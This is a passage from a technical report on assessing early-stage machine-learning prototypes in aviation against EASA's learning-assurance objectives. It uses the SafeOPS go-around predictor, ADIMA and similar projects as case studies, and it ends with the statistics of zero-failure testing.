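This gap is unfortunate because missing data records are hard to recreate later. A team that relied on SESAR's stages to decide what to do next might reach level 6 with good safety and human factors documents but no data quality requirements.

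The finding is provisional because the comparison did not cover all of SESAR's processes or all of EASA's objectives. Lanzi and colleagues say a more systematic analysis would be needed to show which elements a project can assure early and which have to wait, so HUCAN leaves open the question that matters most to an early machine-learning project.

### The dispute over early alignment

The argument for considering certification early is that late changes are expensive. Lanzi and colleagues warn that a team that develops a technology from level 2 to level 6 before contacting the authority may have to redo work, and in the worst case may never obtain approval. Suppose the landing-order network outputs no confidence estimate, and the team learns at level 6 that controllers need one. The team may have to choose a different type of network, train it and repeat most of the tests. EASA offers innovation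 partnership contracts and pre-application services so that companies can discover such problems sooner.

This reasoning is plausible, but in HUCAN's results paper, Lanzi and colleagues give no figure for time or money saved. They list less duplication, faster entry to the market and more predictable costs as advantages. The European Commission's CORDIS page on the project, *Holistic Unified Certification Approach for Novel systems based on advanced automation*, also lists two validation reports on applying the method and the guidelines to case studies. To demonstrate a saving, though, somebody would have to compare projects that aligned early with similar ones that did not, and follow both to certification, which would take years.

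The results paper does report the opinions of prospective users. Representatives of most of SESAR's current AI projects helped shape the work in two workshops. A second group, which included EASA, other authorities, developers and researchers, then reviewed the results. Its members found the assessment method sound and practical, and liked that it added certification to familiar performance areas instead of replacing existing practice. The developers and the organisations that would deploy such systems were more critical. They had difficulty applying the process, asked for operating guidelines, and wanted the toolbox to fit current industrial validation better.

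The reviewers also generally endorsed the comparison with EASA as useful and complete, though the project calls it preliminary. The paper comes from the project itself and does not give the number of reviewers or any ratings. The feedback is good evidence that people in the field want something like HUCAN's method, but weaker evidence that the present version is ready to use.

The main objection is the burden on exploratory work, much of which will never become a product. Suppose, with invented figures, that an institute runs ten projects and two lead to products. If full alignment costs €200,000 per project, the institute spends €2 million, and each product must save €1 million in redesign to recover it. If the institute instead recorded the date, place and weather of every picture, at perhaps €5,000 per project, each product would need to save only €25,000, which is probably less than the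 cost of repeating a few test flights.

The case for early alignment is therefore much stronger for records that take little effort to keep and that a team cannot recreate later than for a full set of approval documents. In line with this, Lavin and colleagues want version control from level 1 but accept rough code there. HUCAN's reviewers similarly wanted to keep room for exploratory research alongside compliance work.

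EASA's objectives can also be hard for a small team to act on. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods satisfy the objectives connected with concepts such as the ODD. A research group that tried to comply early would have to devise its own methods, and an authority might later reject them.

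Another objection is that the available rules may not suit the technology. Lanzi and colleagues see a systemic risk in extending requirements written for supervised learning, which is mostly used for detection and classification, to generative AI and reinforcement learning. If the landing-order prototype learned by trial and error in a simulator, it would have no labelled examples, so a requirement for accurate labels would not apply. The realism of the simulator and the choice of reward would matter a great deal, but rules for labelled data cover neither. Generative AI has other problems, such as fluent but false answers.

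EASA has partly addressed this concern by covering reinforcement learning in proposed Issue 03, though its announcement does not mention generative AI. But a team that planned a reinforcement-learning project around Issue 02 would now have to revise its plans, and may have to do so again when EASA settles the final text. Such a team can safely start with the parts that depend least on the learning technique: the concept of operations, the ODD and the first safety assessment. It would be wise to leave detailed compliance work on training until the rules for its technique are firmer.

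## Which objectives did one early-stage air traffic project meet?

SafeOPS was a European research project that built an experimental tool to warn air traffic controllers of predicted go-arounds, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. The project then compared its work with EASA's objectives. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the project's partners included the German air traffic control provider DFS, the Technical University of Munich and two airlines.

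*Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) compares the SafeOPS project with 26 objectives from EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (Issue 01 of the concept paper). SafeOPS had largely covered the objectives on users, tasks and the operating concept, and had done part of the work on data and training. It had done nothing on security, the ethics assessment or safety risk mitigation.

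The project aimed to complete technology readiness level 1 and part of level 2, as Beller, Kurth and colleagues (2022) explain in *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept*.

### The go-around prediction tool

About three approaches in a thousand end in a go-around, and most go-arounds cause no trouble. The difficult cases occur at busy airports where aircraft land and take off on the same runway. An aircraft that goes around may get too close to one that has just taken off, or one may fly into the turbulent air behind the other. The controller may also learn of the go-around late, because pilots fly and navigate before they use the radio.

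The SafeOPS tool would mark an approaching aircraft on the tower controller's radar screen if it was likely to go around. If the warning came before the next departing aircraft entered the runway, the controller could hold that aircraft back. If the warning was false, the airport would lose one departure slot. If the departing aircraft was already on the runway, the controller could refuse it takeoff clearance, but would then have to send the arriving aircraft around because the runway was occupied. A false warning would then turn a normal landing into a go-around, and it would be hard to tell afterwards that the warning had been false.

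Controllers told the project team that four nautical miles (7.4 km) from the runway is about the last point where they can still change their plans. An aircraft at a typical approach speed is then less than two minutes from the runway. Yet *Complete data pipeline description and ML solution* (Hernández, Beller and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 98% of go-arounds begin within the last two miles. A useful warning therefore has to come before almost any sign of the manoeuvre.

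### Data and labels

The team trained separate models for Frankfurt and Munich airports on data from April 2018 to February 2020. It used routine airport weather reports and the positions that aircraft broadcast, which a network of volunteers and researchers records. The positions were noisy and came only about every ten seconds, while the weather reports came only every half hour and described only conditions on the ground. The two partner airlines supplied better onboard recordings, but only for their own flights, and the team used these for exploration, not prediction.

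Reception near the ground was poor at Munich, so the team had to discard many approaches there, leaving 219,488 approaches and 264,418 departures. The two numbers should be nearly equal over such a long period, so about one approach in six was probably missing.

A program labelled each approach as a landing or a go-around by looking for the point where a descending aircraft began to climb and speed up. The team inspected plots of some of the labelled go-arounds, which could reveal landings that the program had mislabelled. It also compared the totals for certain months with an air traffic control provider's records, which could reveal whether the program was missing many real go-arounds. These checks were sensible because there were several hundred thousand approaches, too many to inspect one by one.

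The program also had to work out which runway each aircraft was approaching. Frankfurt has three parallel runways close together. For eastbound landings on the centre runway, the data contained 162 go-arounds in 4,441 approaches, about ten times the airport's average rate. Hernández and colleagues suspected that the program had assigned some aircraft to the wrong runway. They left the data unchanged because they expected the model, which had many other inputs, to tolerate some errors.

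### Models and performance

The team compared nine common models at the four-mile point. A model that predicted a landing every time would almost always be right, so the team judged the models by precision and recall. Precision is the share of warnings followed by a go-around, and recall is the share of go-arounds that the tool warns about. One simple model predicted 42% of the go-arounds at Frankfurt, but only 7% of its warnings were right.

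The team chose LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. It performed about as well as the best alternatives and trained up to ten times faster. Because the training data contained so few go-arounds, the team added artificial ones by interpolating between real ones. The team also prioritized precision over recall, because controllers would lose confidence in a tool that often gave false alarms.

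The published results changed during the project. *Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management* (Hernández, Beller and colleagues, 2022) reported a recall at four miles of 43% for Frankfurt and 21% for Munich. According to *Human interpretability framework for the selected user stories* (Hernández, Argerich and Beller, 2022), the team found and corrected errors in its data processing, added new inputs and updated the models. The table gives the later results from the impact evaluation. That evaluation identifies the airports only by number, but the traffic figures show which is which.

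| Distance from the runway (nautical miles) | Frankfurt: precision | Frankfurt: recall | Munich: precision | Munich: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.5% | 40.5% | 88.0% | 34.1% |
| 4 | 91.2% | 25.1% | 87.1% | 20.9% |
| 6 | 78.5% | 20.6% | 90.9% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 90.2% | 15.0% | 70.0% | 5.4% |

Most warnings were right, but at four miles the tool missed at least three-quarters of go-arounds. Some of these are probably impossible to predict from such data. For example, a controller may order a go-around because of a vehicle on the runway that the data do not show. The percentages also come from few warnings. The precision for Munich at eight miles, for instance, is consistent with seven correct warnings out of ten.

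Recall at Frankfurt was lower than in the earlier results, falling from 43% to 25% at four miles and from 63% to 40% at two. The wrongly assigned runways may explain part of the drop. In the first Frankfurt model, the most important input was the aircraft's distance from the centreline of its assigned runway. An aircraft on a normal approach would seem far off course if the program had assigned it to the neighbouring runway. If the program made this mistake mainly with go-arounds, the model could have learned to recognise the mistake instead of the go-around.

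The results at two miles may still be too optimistic. Two of the inputs describe how much the aircraft's vertical speed and direction vary, and the impact evaluation defines them over a window from 30 seconds before each point to 30 seconds after it. An aircraft covers about a mile in 30 seconds, so at the two-mile point the window could include the beginning of some go-arounds. A live tool would not yet have the data from the second half of that window.

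### The risk framework and the simulation

The project's safety work used the Accident-Incident Model, a set of diagrams from Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation. Each diagram shows the barriers that prevent one type of accident and the failures that could defeat each barrier. In some places either of two failures is enough, while in others both have to happen, as when a controller gives an unsafe clearance and the pilot follows it without noticing the error.

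In *Integrated risk framework*, Abate and Humm (2022) used the diagrams for five dangers: collisions in the air, collisions on the runway, wake turbulence, flying into the ground and running off the runway. They marked each failure that a go-around warning could make more or less likely, and asked controllers to judge the size of the effect. The main benefit was time, because a controller who expects a go-around can check the surrounding traffic and prepare a plan before the workload rises.

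They also found new hazards. A controller might treat a forecast as a certainty, or might cancel a take-off that has already begun, which could cause the aircraft to run off the runway. Abate and Humm considered these effects very unlikely and much smaller than the benefits, but they helped develop the concept, and the analysis did not use the model's measured error rates.

Five controllers then tried the concept in a simple laptop simulation during four workshops between May and September 2022. When the warnings were correct, the controllers changed their plans, avoided conflicts and had a lower peak workload. False warnings reduced the airport's capacity and gave the controllers more to coordinate.

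The simulation used dense traffic and poor visibility. Controllers estimated that visibility at Munich is this poor 20–25% of the time, and said that in good visibility they would use the warnings only for awareness. They also knew before each run whether the aircraft would go around. The results therefore show what controllers can do with a correct warning, but not how they would react to a surprise or how much they would trust the tool after months of use.

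### The results for each objective

The table uses the codes from Issue 01, some of which have a different meaning in Issue 02. In Issue 01, for example, SA-01 covers performance metrics and SA-02 covers the safety assessment, which became SA-01 in Issue 02. Beller and colleagues described the project's progress but did not grade every objective, so the statuses in the table summarise their descriptions.

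| Objective | What SafeOPS did | Status | Stated reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO-01: identify the end users | Identified controllers and pilots, with their roles | Met | Left other users, such as trainers and maintainers, for later |
| CO-02: identify their tasks | Identified four, such as monitoring the distance between aircraft | Met | None |
| CO-03: define the system | Wrote scenarios, use cases and requirements | Partly met | Procedures, training and staffing were premature for exploratory research |
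| CO-04: describe the concept of operations | Developed an initial concept in workshops with users | Largely met | None |
| CO-05: analyse the system's functions | Listed the subsystems and broke down the AI part | Partly met | Details of the other parts were outside the scope |
| CL-01: assign an AI level | Suggested Level 1B afterwards | Partly met | None |
| SA-01: define performance and reliability metrics | Chose precision and recall | Largely met | Left reliability for later |
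| SA-02: assess the system's safety | Made a preliminary analysis with the risk framework | Partly met | A full assessment was premature for exploratory research |
| IS-01 and IS-02: identify and reduce security risks | Nothing | Not attempted | Not part of the project's plan |
| ET-01: assess the ethics of the system | Nothing | Not attempted | Nobody considered it when planning the project |
| ET-02: comply with data protection law | Removed identities from airline data and signed agreements on their use | Met | None |
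| DA-02: write requirements for the component | Wrote functional, operational and non-functional requirements | Partly met | Safety, security and interface requirements were outside the scope |
| DA-03: describe the architecture | Made an initial description | Partly met | Left the details, especially the interfaces, for later |
| DM-01 and DM-03: set data quality requirements and collect data that meet them | Examined and cleaned the data without formal requirements | Partly met | The process did not start from requirements |
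| DM-04: ensure good labels | Inspected samples and compared totals | Partly met | No detailed requirements for label quality |
| DM-06 and DM-07: document how the data were prepared | Documented the cleaning steps and the inputs | Met | Preparation in real time is still untested |
| DM-09: separate the training, validation and test data | Separated them | Met, according to the project | None |
| LM-01, LM-02, LM-05 and LM-09: describe, plan, train and test the model | Compared models and kept versions of code and results | Partly met | Wrote only general requirements before choosing a model |
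| Implementation on the target hardware | Nothing | Not attempted | Outside the scope |
| SRM-01 and SRM-02: decide on and provide added protection | Nothing | Not attempted | The project had not defined all the other activities |

Beller and colleagues conclude that SafeOPS covered most of the objectives relevant at its stage. That conclusion depends on the project's own selection of which objectives were relevant. None of the learning objectives it chose concerns generalisation or robustness, although EASA's definition of learning assurance covers both.

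The project also discussed explainability, but only in general terms. It used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, so a controller could see, for example, that wind was the main reason for a warning. Abate and Humm report that controllers want such reasons to help them learn how the tool works, even if they are sometimes too busy to read them.

The claim to have met DM-09 is questionable because the objective requires the data sets to be independent. For its first models, the team divided the approaches at random, so two aircraft that landed minutes apart in the same storm could be in different sets. This matters because go-arounds come in clusters. Frankfurt had 246 in the first 60 days of 2020, compared with 650 in all of 2019. The most important input in the first Munich model was the week of the year, so the model may partly have learned which weeks had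 many go-arounds and then been tested on the same weeks. Putting whole weeks into one set or the other would have made the test fairer.

### Gaps from immaturity and gaps from planning

SafeOPS could not have met some objectives, however it had planned its work. It had no target hardware on which to verify a model. It also could not complete a full safety assessment, because that needs a settled design and reliable performance figures for the component, and the team was still correcting its data in the last months.

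Security and ethics were missing for a different reason, since the project had not included them in its plan. A small team could have started both with a written analysis. For example, the tool depends on positions that aircraft broadcast, so the team could have considered what would happen if somebody broadcast false ones. The project was trying to complete part of SESAR's readiness level 2, and Beller and colleagues point out that the criteria for that level also cover security.

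Issue 01 has an annex of ethics questions adapted to aviation, on topics such as human oversight, privacy and accountability. A team can answer many of these from the operating concept alone, but others have to wait. For example, controllers might lose some of their skill at handling unexpected go-arounds, and according to the impact evaluation, only long-term studies could show whether this happens.

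The missing AI level was the easiest gap to avoid. The project could have assigned the level as soon as Issue 01 appeared, because everyone knew that controllers would make the decisions with the tool's support.

SafeOPS did not meet the safety risk mitigation objective, SRM-01, which requires a project to define the activities for all the other building blocks. Beller and colleagues say that SafeOPS had not yet done so. Some of the undefined activities concerned security and ethics, which were outside the project's plan, so SafeOPS would not have met SRM-01 even with a more mature tool.

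Beller and colleagues nevertheless expect added protection to be valuable when such a tool first enters service, while users gain experience of its safety and usability. SafeOPS already had enough material for a provisional analysis. If the tool misses a go-around, controllers can fall back on existing procedures. That fallback would weaken if controllers began to assume that no warning meant the aircraft would land. Training and a well-designed display might prevent this, but a monitor that checked the model's output would not.

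### The project's seven added guidelines

Beller and colleagues also proposed seven guidelines of their own to supplement EASA's objectives:

1. Look for possible solutions without machine learning when first planning the project.
2. Identify the users' abilities and limits, such as how well they can interpret a probability.
3. Determine what new or different training the users need.
4. Choose features of the technology that suit the users' abilities and limits.
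5. Define measures of how well people and the system perform together, including workload and trust.
6. Examine every kind of output the system can give, including wrong ones, and its effect on operations.
7. If the tool has to work in real time, specify how quickly it must prepare the data.

The first guideline came from the users, some of whom told the team early on that they would be happy with a fast, reliable indication that a go-around had already begun. Such a detector would give them less time than a prediction, but it would not have to predict what the crew would do, and it could cover go-arounds that are impossible to predict. Beller and colleagues accept that it would be easier to introduce, both economically and from a regulatory standpoint.

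The project continued with prediction because that was its research topic and the workshops suggested that predictions could offer additional benefits. It listed real-time detection as a possible case study. Comparing the two directly would have been useful, since a prediction tool that misses three-quarters of go-arounds needs a clear advantage over a simpler detector. A team that wants to follow this guideline should do so before it applies for funding, while it can still change the topic.

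Guidelines 2 to 5 concern people, and a project today would find much of this advice in the human factors objectives of Issue 02.

The sixth guideline is especially useful for a tool whose positive results are rare. The team's early scenarios concentrated on correct warnings. Only the later simulation examined false warnings, and it showed that they reduced capacity.

### Data quality requirements as the main open task

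Beller and colleagues identify writing and checking data quality requirements as the most important task left open. They argue that people outside the development team, including controllers, other researchers, funders and regulators, need a thorough account of the data before they can judge any claim about the model. They also recommend that SESAR add data quality requirements to its maturity criteria for AI projects. The HUCAN project later found no direct counterpart to learning assurance in those criteria, so SESAR may not have adopted the recommendation.

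The project's experience supports this view. If the team had required at the start that the assigned runway match the airport's records for 99.9% of approaches, the centre runway at Frankfurt would probably have failed the check, and the team would have had to correct the data before training. Because there was no such requirement, the team had to decide informally whether the anomaly it noticed mattered.

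Written requirements help only if somebody checks the data against them. One of the project's early requirements was for information on the pilots' inputs to the aircraft. The impact evaluation lists no such information among the model's inputs, and broadcast positions could not have supplied it. A formal check would have forced the team to find another source or explain why the model could do without this information.

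A small project can also meet data quality requirements. This takes a clear idea of the intended use and enough time to compare samples with a trustworthy source, but no aircraft hardware or finished model. SafeOPS already had a trustworthy source for monthly go-around totals.

### Limits of the comparison

Several objectives were easier for SafeOPS than they would be for other projects, because its users were licensed professionals with well-documented tasks and one of its partners employed some of them. A start-up developing a system for a new kind of aircraft might find even CO-01 and CO-02 difficult.

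The project also assessed itself. The guidelines list five internal reviewers, four of whom were also authors, and no external ones. EASA did not judge the work and might have been stricter. For example, EASA expects a defined operational design domain (ODD) for CO-04. The project described operating conditions and limitations in its workshops, but an assessor might also want exact ranges for wind, visibility and traffic.

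EASA published Issue 01 midway through the project, after the team had planned its work. The comparison therefore shows how much of EASA's list an ordinary research project covers without trying to. A team that had the objectives from the start could probably do better with little extra work, at least on the AI level, data quality requirements and a first look at security and ethics.

EASA has since reorganised and extended the list, so the same project would get different results under Issue 02, especially on human factors. The codes and totals from 2022 are therefore more out of date than the reasons for the gaps, which were missing hardware, unsettled designs and work that nobody had planned to do.

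## Do other prototypes meet and miss the same objectives?

Other prototypes mostly meet and miss the same objectives as SafeOPS. Their developers began with the operating concept and the operational design domain (ODD), and few reached target hardware, in-service monitoring or safety risk mitigation. The clearest exception is ADIMA, a small system for aircraft lighting, which ran on real avionics hardware while some of its basic definitions were still unsettled.

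The comparison can only be rough. Each team chose which objectives to consider and decided for itself what counted as meeting them.

### The projects

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes ADIMA, which identifies the type of device plugged into an aircraft's shared computers. In the prototype, the devices are LEDs of four colours. The computer sends a series of currents through an LED and measures the voltages, and a small neural network recognises the colour from the resulting curve. The intended uses are cabin lighting, at development assurance level D, and emergency lighting, at level A.

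*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) presents a digital twin of the UK's en route airspace, a simulation that draws on data from the real airspace. NATS, the UK's main air traffic service provider, is developing the twin with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to train and test AI agents that control air traffic.

Two related studies at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) applied EASA's objectives to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance program that combines neural networks with the "safety net" lookup table. The first was Werner's 2025 master's thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* developed the work further in 2026. DLR researchers also wrote autoSAFE, which Christensen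 and colleagues use to derive an ODD from recorded data. The last project is Air Sight, the vehicle-recognition system that Sridhar and colleagues scored out of 100.

The readiness levels in the table use NASA's scale and are inferences from the tests that each team describes.

| Project | Inferred readiness | Objectives attempted | Main evidence | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADIMA | 4 | Issue 02, without ethics, explainability and human factors | Tests with seven LEDs on two types of avionics module | 13 entries, including the safety assessment and the ODD parameters |
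| UK digital twin | 4 to 5 | Those on data, learning and explanations that bear on accuracy | Statistical tests of predicted flights; benchmarks for generated scenarios | Safety, security and ethics, and much of the planned evidence |
| PYCASX | 3 to 4 | Seven of more than 100 | An operating concept, a breakdown of functions and two ODDs | Data management and most later steps |
| autoSAFE | 3 | Contributions to 11 | ODDs derived from about a million recorded states | The rest of what those 11 objectives require |
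| Air Sight | 3 to 4 | Level D processes under DO-178C, not EASA's list | A score of 74.7 out of 100 | Monitoring, usability, audits and a process for updates |

Published comparisons at levels 5 and 6 are hard to find. One industrial candidate is a runway alignment system for helicopters, which Dalla Corte studied with the manufacturer Leonardo in *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (2026). The study uses the system as a test case for a safety assessment process, so the system's own maturity is hard to judge.

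The thesis is still a useful contrast because it starts from safety instead of data. The system's network predicts changes in the helicopter's trajectory, and Dalla Corte proposes judging it by its exceedance rate, which is how often its error is larger than a set limit. With a limit of two degrees, for example, three larger errors in 1,000 predictions would give a rate of 0.3%. This rate is easier to use in a safety assessment than an average error, which can be low even if a few predictions are dangerously wrong.

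### Definitions and data

The DLR studies did the most detailed work on definitions. Their ODD for the network that gives turning advice has 16 attributes, whereas MLEAP, a research project for EASA, used six for a similar system. One of the extra attributes is how fast the aircraft can turn. When Werner halved the turn rate in the simulation that produces the correct advice, the best advice for some aircraft further away changed from a weak right turn to a strong one. MLEAP's ODD would allow data from either simulation, so a team using it could train a network on advice that was wrong for their aircraft.

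A detailed ODD can still be unrealistic. Both DLR studies set the pilot's reaction time and the GPS error to zero. The researchers did this for simplicity and to match earlier research, but taken literally, the ODD would exclude every real flight. They counted DA-03, the objective on ODD parameters, as partly fulfilled for a different reason, which is that it also calls for the distribution of values within each range, and this depends on data that a team collects later.

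Christensen and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, deriving the ODD from data. They tested autoSAFE on 622,110 recorded states for climbing and descending advice and 385,925 for turning advice. They already knew the true ODD for both, so they could check the result. They set the threshold so that the derived ODD should wrongly exclude at most 10% of new situations like the recorded ones.

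More than 99% of the test situations that the derived ODDs accepted were inside the true ODDs. But the derived ODDs accepted only 59% of the situations inside the true ODDs for climbing and descending advice, and 46% for turning advice, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the true ODDs. The method also does not show where operation is safe, since an unsafe condition in the recordings remains in the derived ODD.

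Werner objects that an ODD built entirely from an existing dataset could not guide data collection, which is one of an ODD's purposes. EASA's text does not make clear whether such an ODD would be acceptable.

ADIMA shows that a data objective can look easier to meet than it is. The team measured 20 LEDs of each colour 20 times each, which gave 1,600 curves, and the network recognised every colour correctly in both the training and validation data. However, the team split the curves at random, so measurements of the same LED could be in both sets. SafeOPS had a similar problem with approaches flown in the same storm.

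A later test, at temperatures up to 65°C, happened to include a different type of green LED that behaved like a blue one. ADIMA's check for unfamiliar devices did not detect it. The network also misclassified some yellow LEDs at higher temperatures, which Luettig and colleagues say needs further inspection. They count DA-03 as not covered, even though they listed possible ODD parameters and tested two of them, temperature and cable length.

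The UK digital twin has far more data, with records of over 20 million flights since 2016, but its labels still need checking. According to Keane and colleagues, the records sometimes show the instruction "descend now" where the controller said "descend when ready", which would make a simulated aircraft start its descent too early. Listening to the radio calls would take too long at this scale, so the team uses radar tracks to measure how long each pilot waited and corrects the label. The SafeOPS team noticed suspicious runway assignments in its data but left them in.

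### ADIMA's tests on target hardware

ADIMA's developers converted their trained networks into C code and ran it first on a PC to find programming errors, then on the avionics modules with live measurements. In the final test, two modules of different types had to identify seven LEDs and assign them to three lighting tasks in order of importance. The system passed every test.

The team could do this early because the networks are tiny and it already had the modules. The software had to fit into 1 MB on a dated single-core processor, and one network's hidden layers have only 12 neurons in total. Existing avionics hardware could run the software, so nobody had to develop or certify a special processor. A network that finds runways in camera images would need much more computing power. Target-hardware verification therefore seems to come late mainly because most teams lack the hardware, or a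 model small enough to run on it, and not because the rest of the project has to be mature first.

Luettig and colleagues still list two implementation entries as uncovered after the tests. Bench tests with seven LEDs are also weak evidence about performance over years of service in an aircraft.

The other projects follow the usual pattern. PYCASX is a Python program connected to a flight simulator, and Sridhar and colleagues ran their automated checks of Air Sight on an ordinary computer. The digital twin differs because it does not have to run on an aircraft. Its nearest equivalent is a timing requirement that an AI agent and the simulation should ideally exchange messages within one radar update, about six seconds. Keane and colleagues describe how to test this but do not report a result.

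### Monitoring in service

Most of these projects have weak monitoring or are still planning it. Air Sight scored 55 out of 100 for monitoring after approval. The digital twin recently gained a live data feed, and its developers want it to warn AI agents when the data arrive late or fall outside the conditions in which its predictions are reliable.

Some of this work could start earlier. In Issue 02, SA-02 covers the choice of data to record, and SA-03 covers the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. Neither requires in-service data. Christensen and colleagues suggest that autoSAFE could supply part of both, since its closeness score is a metric with a threshold. A team would still have to choose safety targets and decide how often to review the results.

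### Protection without a mitigation decision

ADIMA and PYCASX both include the kind of protection SRM-02 calls for. ADIMA needs it because its colour-recognising network cannot tell when a device is not an LED. In the tests, the network gave a wrong answer for every motor and every empty socket, usually with about 100% confidence. Treating another device as an LED could start a fire, which the team classes as catastrophic.

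A second network, an autoencoder, therefore checks each curve first. It compresses the curve to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. A large reconstruction error means the curve is unlike the training data. The table gives the typical errors the team found.

| Device | Typical reconstruction error | Compared with an intact LED |
|---|---|---|
| Intact LED | 0.00006 | 1 |
| Aged LED that still works | 0.0001 | 1.7 times |
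| Failed LED | 0.001 | 17 times |
| Unknown device | 0.1 | about 1,700 times |
| Empty socket | 10 | about 170,000 times |

The check easily rejects motors, which matters most for preventing a fire. It is much worse at distinguishing new LEDs from aged ones because both produce similar errors. It marked 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged LEDs as new. The team accepts both figures, partly because an aged LED still lights up. But one of the team's requirements limits false positives about an LED's health to 5%, so the 14% would be too high if "aged" counted as unhealthy.

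For emergency lighting, the design also uses two kinds of hardware module with separately trained networks, so one fault is less likely to put out all the lights. The lights could switch on automatically if the controlling module stopped sending commands.

In PYCASX, the safety net provides the protection. Werner treats it as a way to meet the ordinary design requirement that the compressed system give the same advice as the original tables.

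Such protection alone does not meet the mitigation objectives, because SRM-01 also requires a judgement about the residual risk, which a study of seven objectives cannot supply. Luettig and colleagues' lists of uncovered and inapplicable objectives both omit SRM-01 and SRM-02. Keane and colleagues leave safety out because their twin is for training and testing, and the autoSAFE mapping omits both objectives.

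### What counts as "met"

The DLR researchers divided each objective into requirements and judged whether PYCASX fulfilled each one completely or partly. The resulting percentages depend heavily on which requirements they counted. Werner's thesis reports 76.9% completely fulfilled, and the 2026 study reports 72.2%, although its own table works out at 72.7%. The thesis figure is higher because it includes two more requirements, DA-06 and LM-01, for descriptions of the component's architecture and the model's architecture, and counts both as complete.

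| What to count | Completely fulfilled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements in the thesis | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| Requirements in the 2026 table | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Whole objectives in the 2026 table | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| All EASA objectives, using the thesis | 4 of more than 100 | under 4% |

These figures are all correct, but only the last indicates how far PYCASX is from approval, and even that one gives a list of users the same weight as a full safety assessment. The researchers say their framework covers only a subset of the objectives and cannot support a complete assurance case.

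The number of gaps in ADIMA's coverage depends on its use as well as its evidence. It has 13 uncovered entries as an emergency light but six as a cabin light, because the other seven do not apply at level D. However, Luettig and colleagues found that most of EASA's objectives apply at every assurance level, and that levels B and C differ mainly in how much independent checking they require.

The team also excluded the whole explainability family because the crew does not interact with ADIMA. This seems too broad, because the family includes objectives on monitoring inputs and outputs, which ADIMA's autoencoder partly does, and on explanations for engineers and accident investigators. The team placed ADIMA at Level 3B because it works without human involvement, but Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

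A total score can also hide a failure in one category. Sridhar and colleagues rate Air Sight's total of 74.7 as "moderate assurance" and conclude that the system meets the criteria for level D. It scored 90.0 for verification and validation but only 52.5 for quality assurance. If the quality assurance score had been zero, the total would still have been 64.2, and assurance is rated insufficient only below 60.

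The scores also do not measure safety. Air Sight received 92 for robustness but missed a quarter of the vehicles when the team added noise to the images. It received 87 for human factors in one part of the assessment and 52 for usability in another, where users had trouble interpreting its decisions in fast-changing situations.

An assurance case makes gaps easier to see because every claim needs supporting evidence. Keane and colleagues start from the claim that the digital twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, then divide it into claims about data, simulation, flight prediction and AI agents. They do not yet claim to have assured the twin, and they say they are not currently trying to meet certification requirements.

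Their case also shows that a claim can have evidence but no pass mark. For the language model that generates traffic scenarios, the team requires a perfect score on basic benchmarks, which GPT-5 achieved after feedback on its mistakes. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the team compared the spread of predicted descent times with real ones and found a typical difference of about 32 seconds, but set no limit for this difference. The standard industry model gives only one prediction per descent, so it cannot serve as a benchmark for the spread. For now, the team relies on visual similarity and on improvement over its own earlier models. A future user of the twin would have to decide whether 32 seconds is good enough.

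Luettig and colleagues used the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA supports, to make a similar argument for ADIMA. A developer must show that the requirements capture what people want from the system, that the system meets those requirements, and that anything extra in it is harmless. The team marked where its argument fails. For example, it could not show that its list of ODD parameters was complete, and it had no accepted measure of whether it had tested enough. EASA's guidance raises the same difficulties, but a list of covered and uncovered codes does not show why an objective is still open.

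The autoSAFE mapping is the most cautious of the assessments. Christensen and colleagues describe its entries as potential contributions to an assurance case, not as compliance. They explain what the method could and could not supply for each of the 11 objectives. For LM-12, on the stability of the trained model, autoSAFE can suggest which conditions to test, but someone still has to run the model under them. A later applicant can tell from an entry like this how much work remains.

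Developers made all these assessments of their own work, so the resulting percentages and scores do not commit an authority to anything. An agreement with an authority, such as the one between Collins and the FAA on the cruise-level adviser, settles which evidence the authority will accept.

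## How much can limited test data show about safety?

Limited test data can show that a component is unsafe far more easily than that it is safe. A few failures are enough to reject a design, but showing that failures are rare takes hundreds or thousands of independent tests. Quantitative objectives are therefore the hardest for a prototype to meet. A team can list its users before it trains a model, but to state a miss rate with confidence, it needs a frozen model, reliable labels and many examples of the event the model must detect.

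### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which says that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. A component with a failure probability above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

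*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact number of trials needed for any confidence *c* as *n* = ln(1 − *c*)/ln(1 − *p*). The table compares this exact bound with the approximation.

| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
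| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the invented runway finder, which had three successful test approaches in fog. Its network could still be wrong on more than half of foggy approaches. The safety assessment allowed one error in 200. Showing that the network meets that limit would take about 600 foggy test approaches without an error.

A test can still show the required reliability after a failure, but it needs more runs. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* puts the number of runs needed to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence at 297 with no failures, 472 with one and 626 with two.

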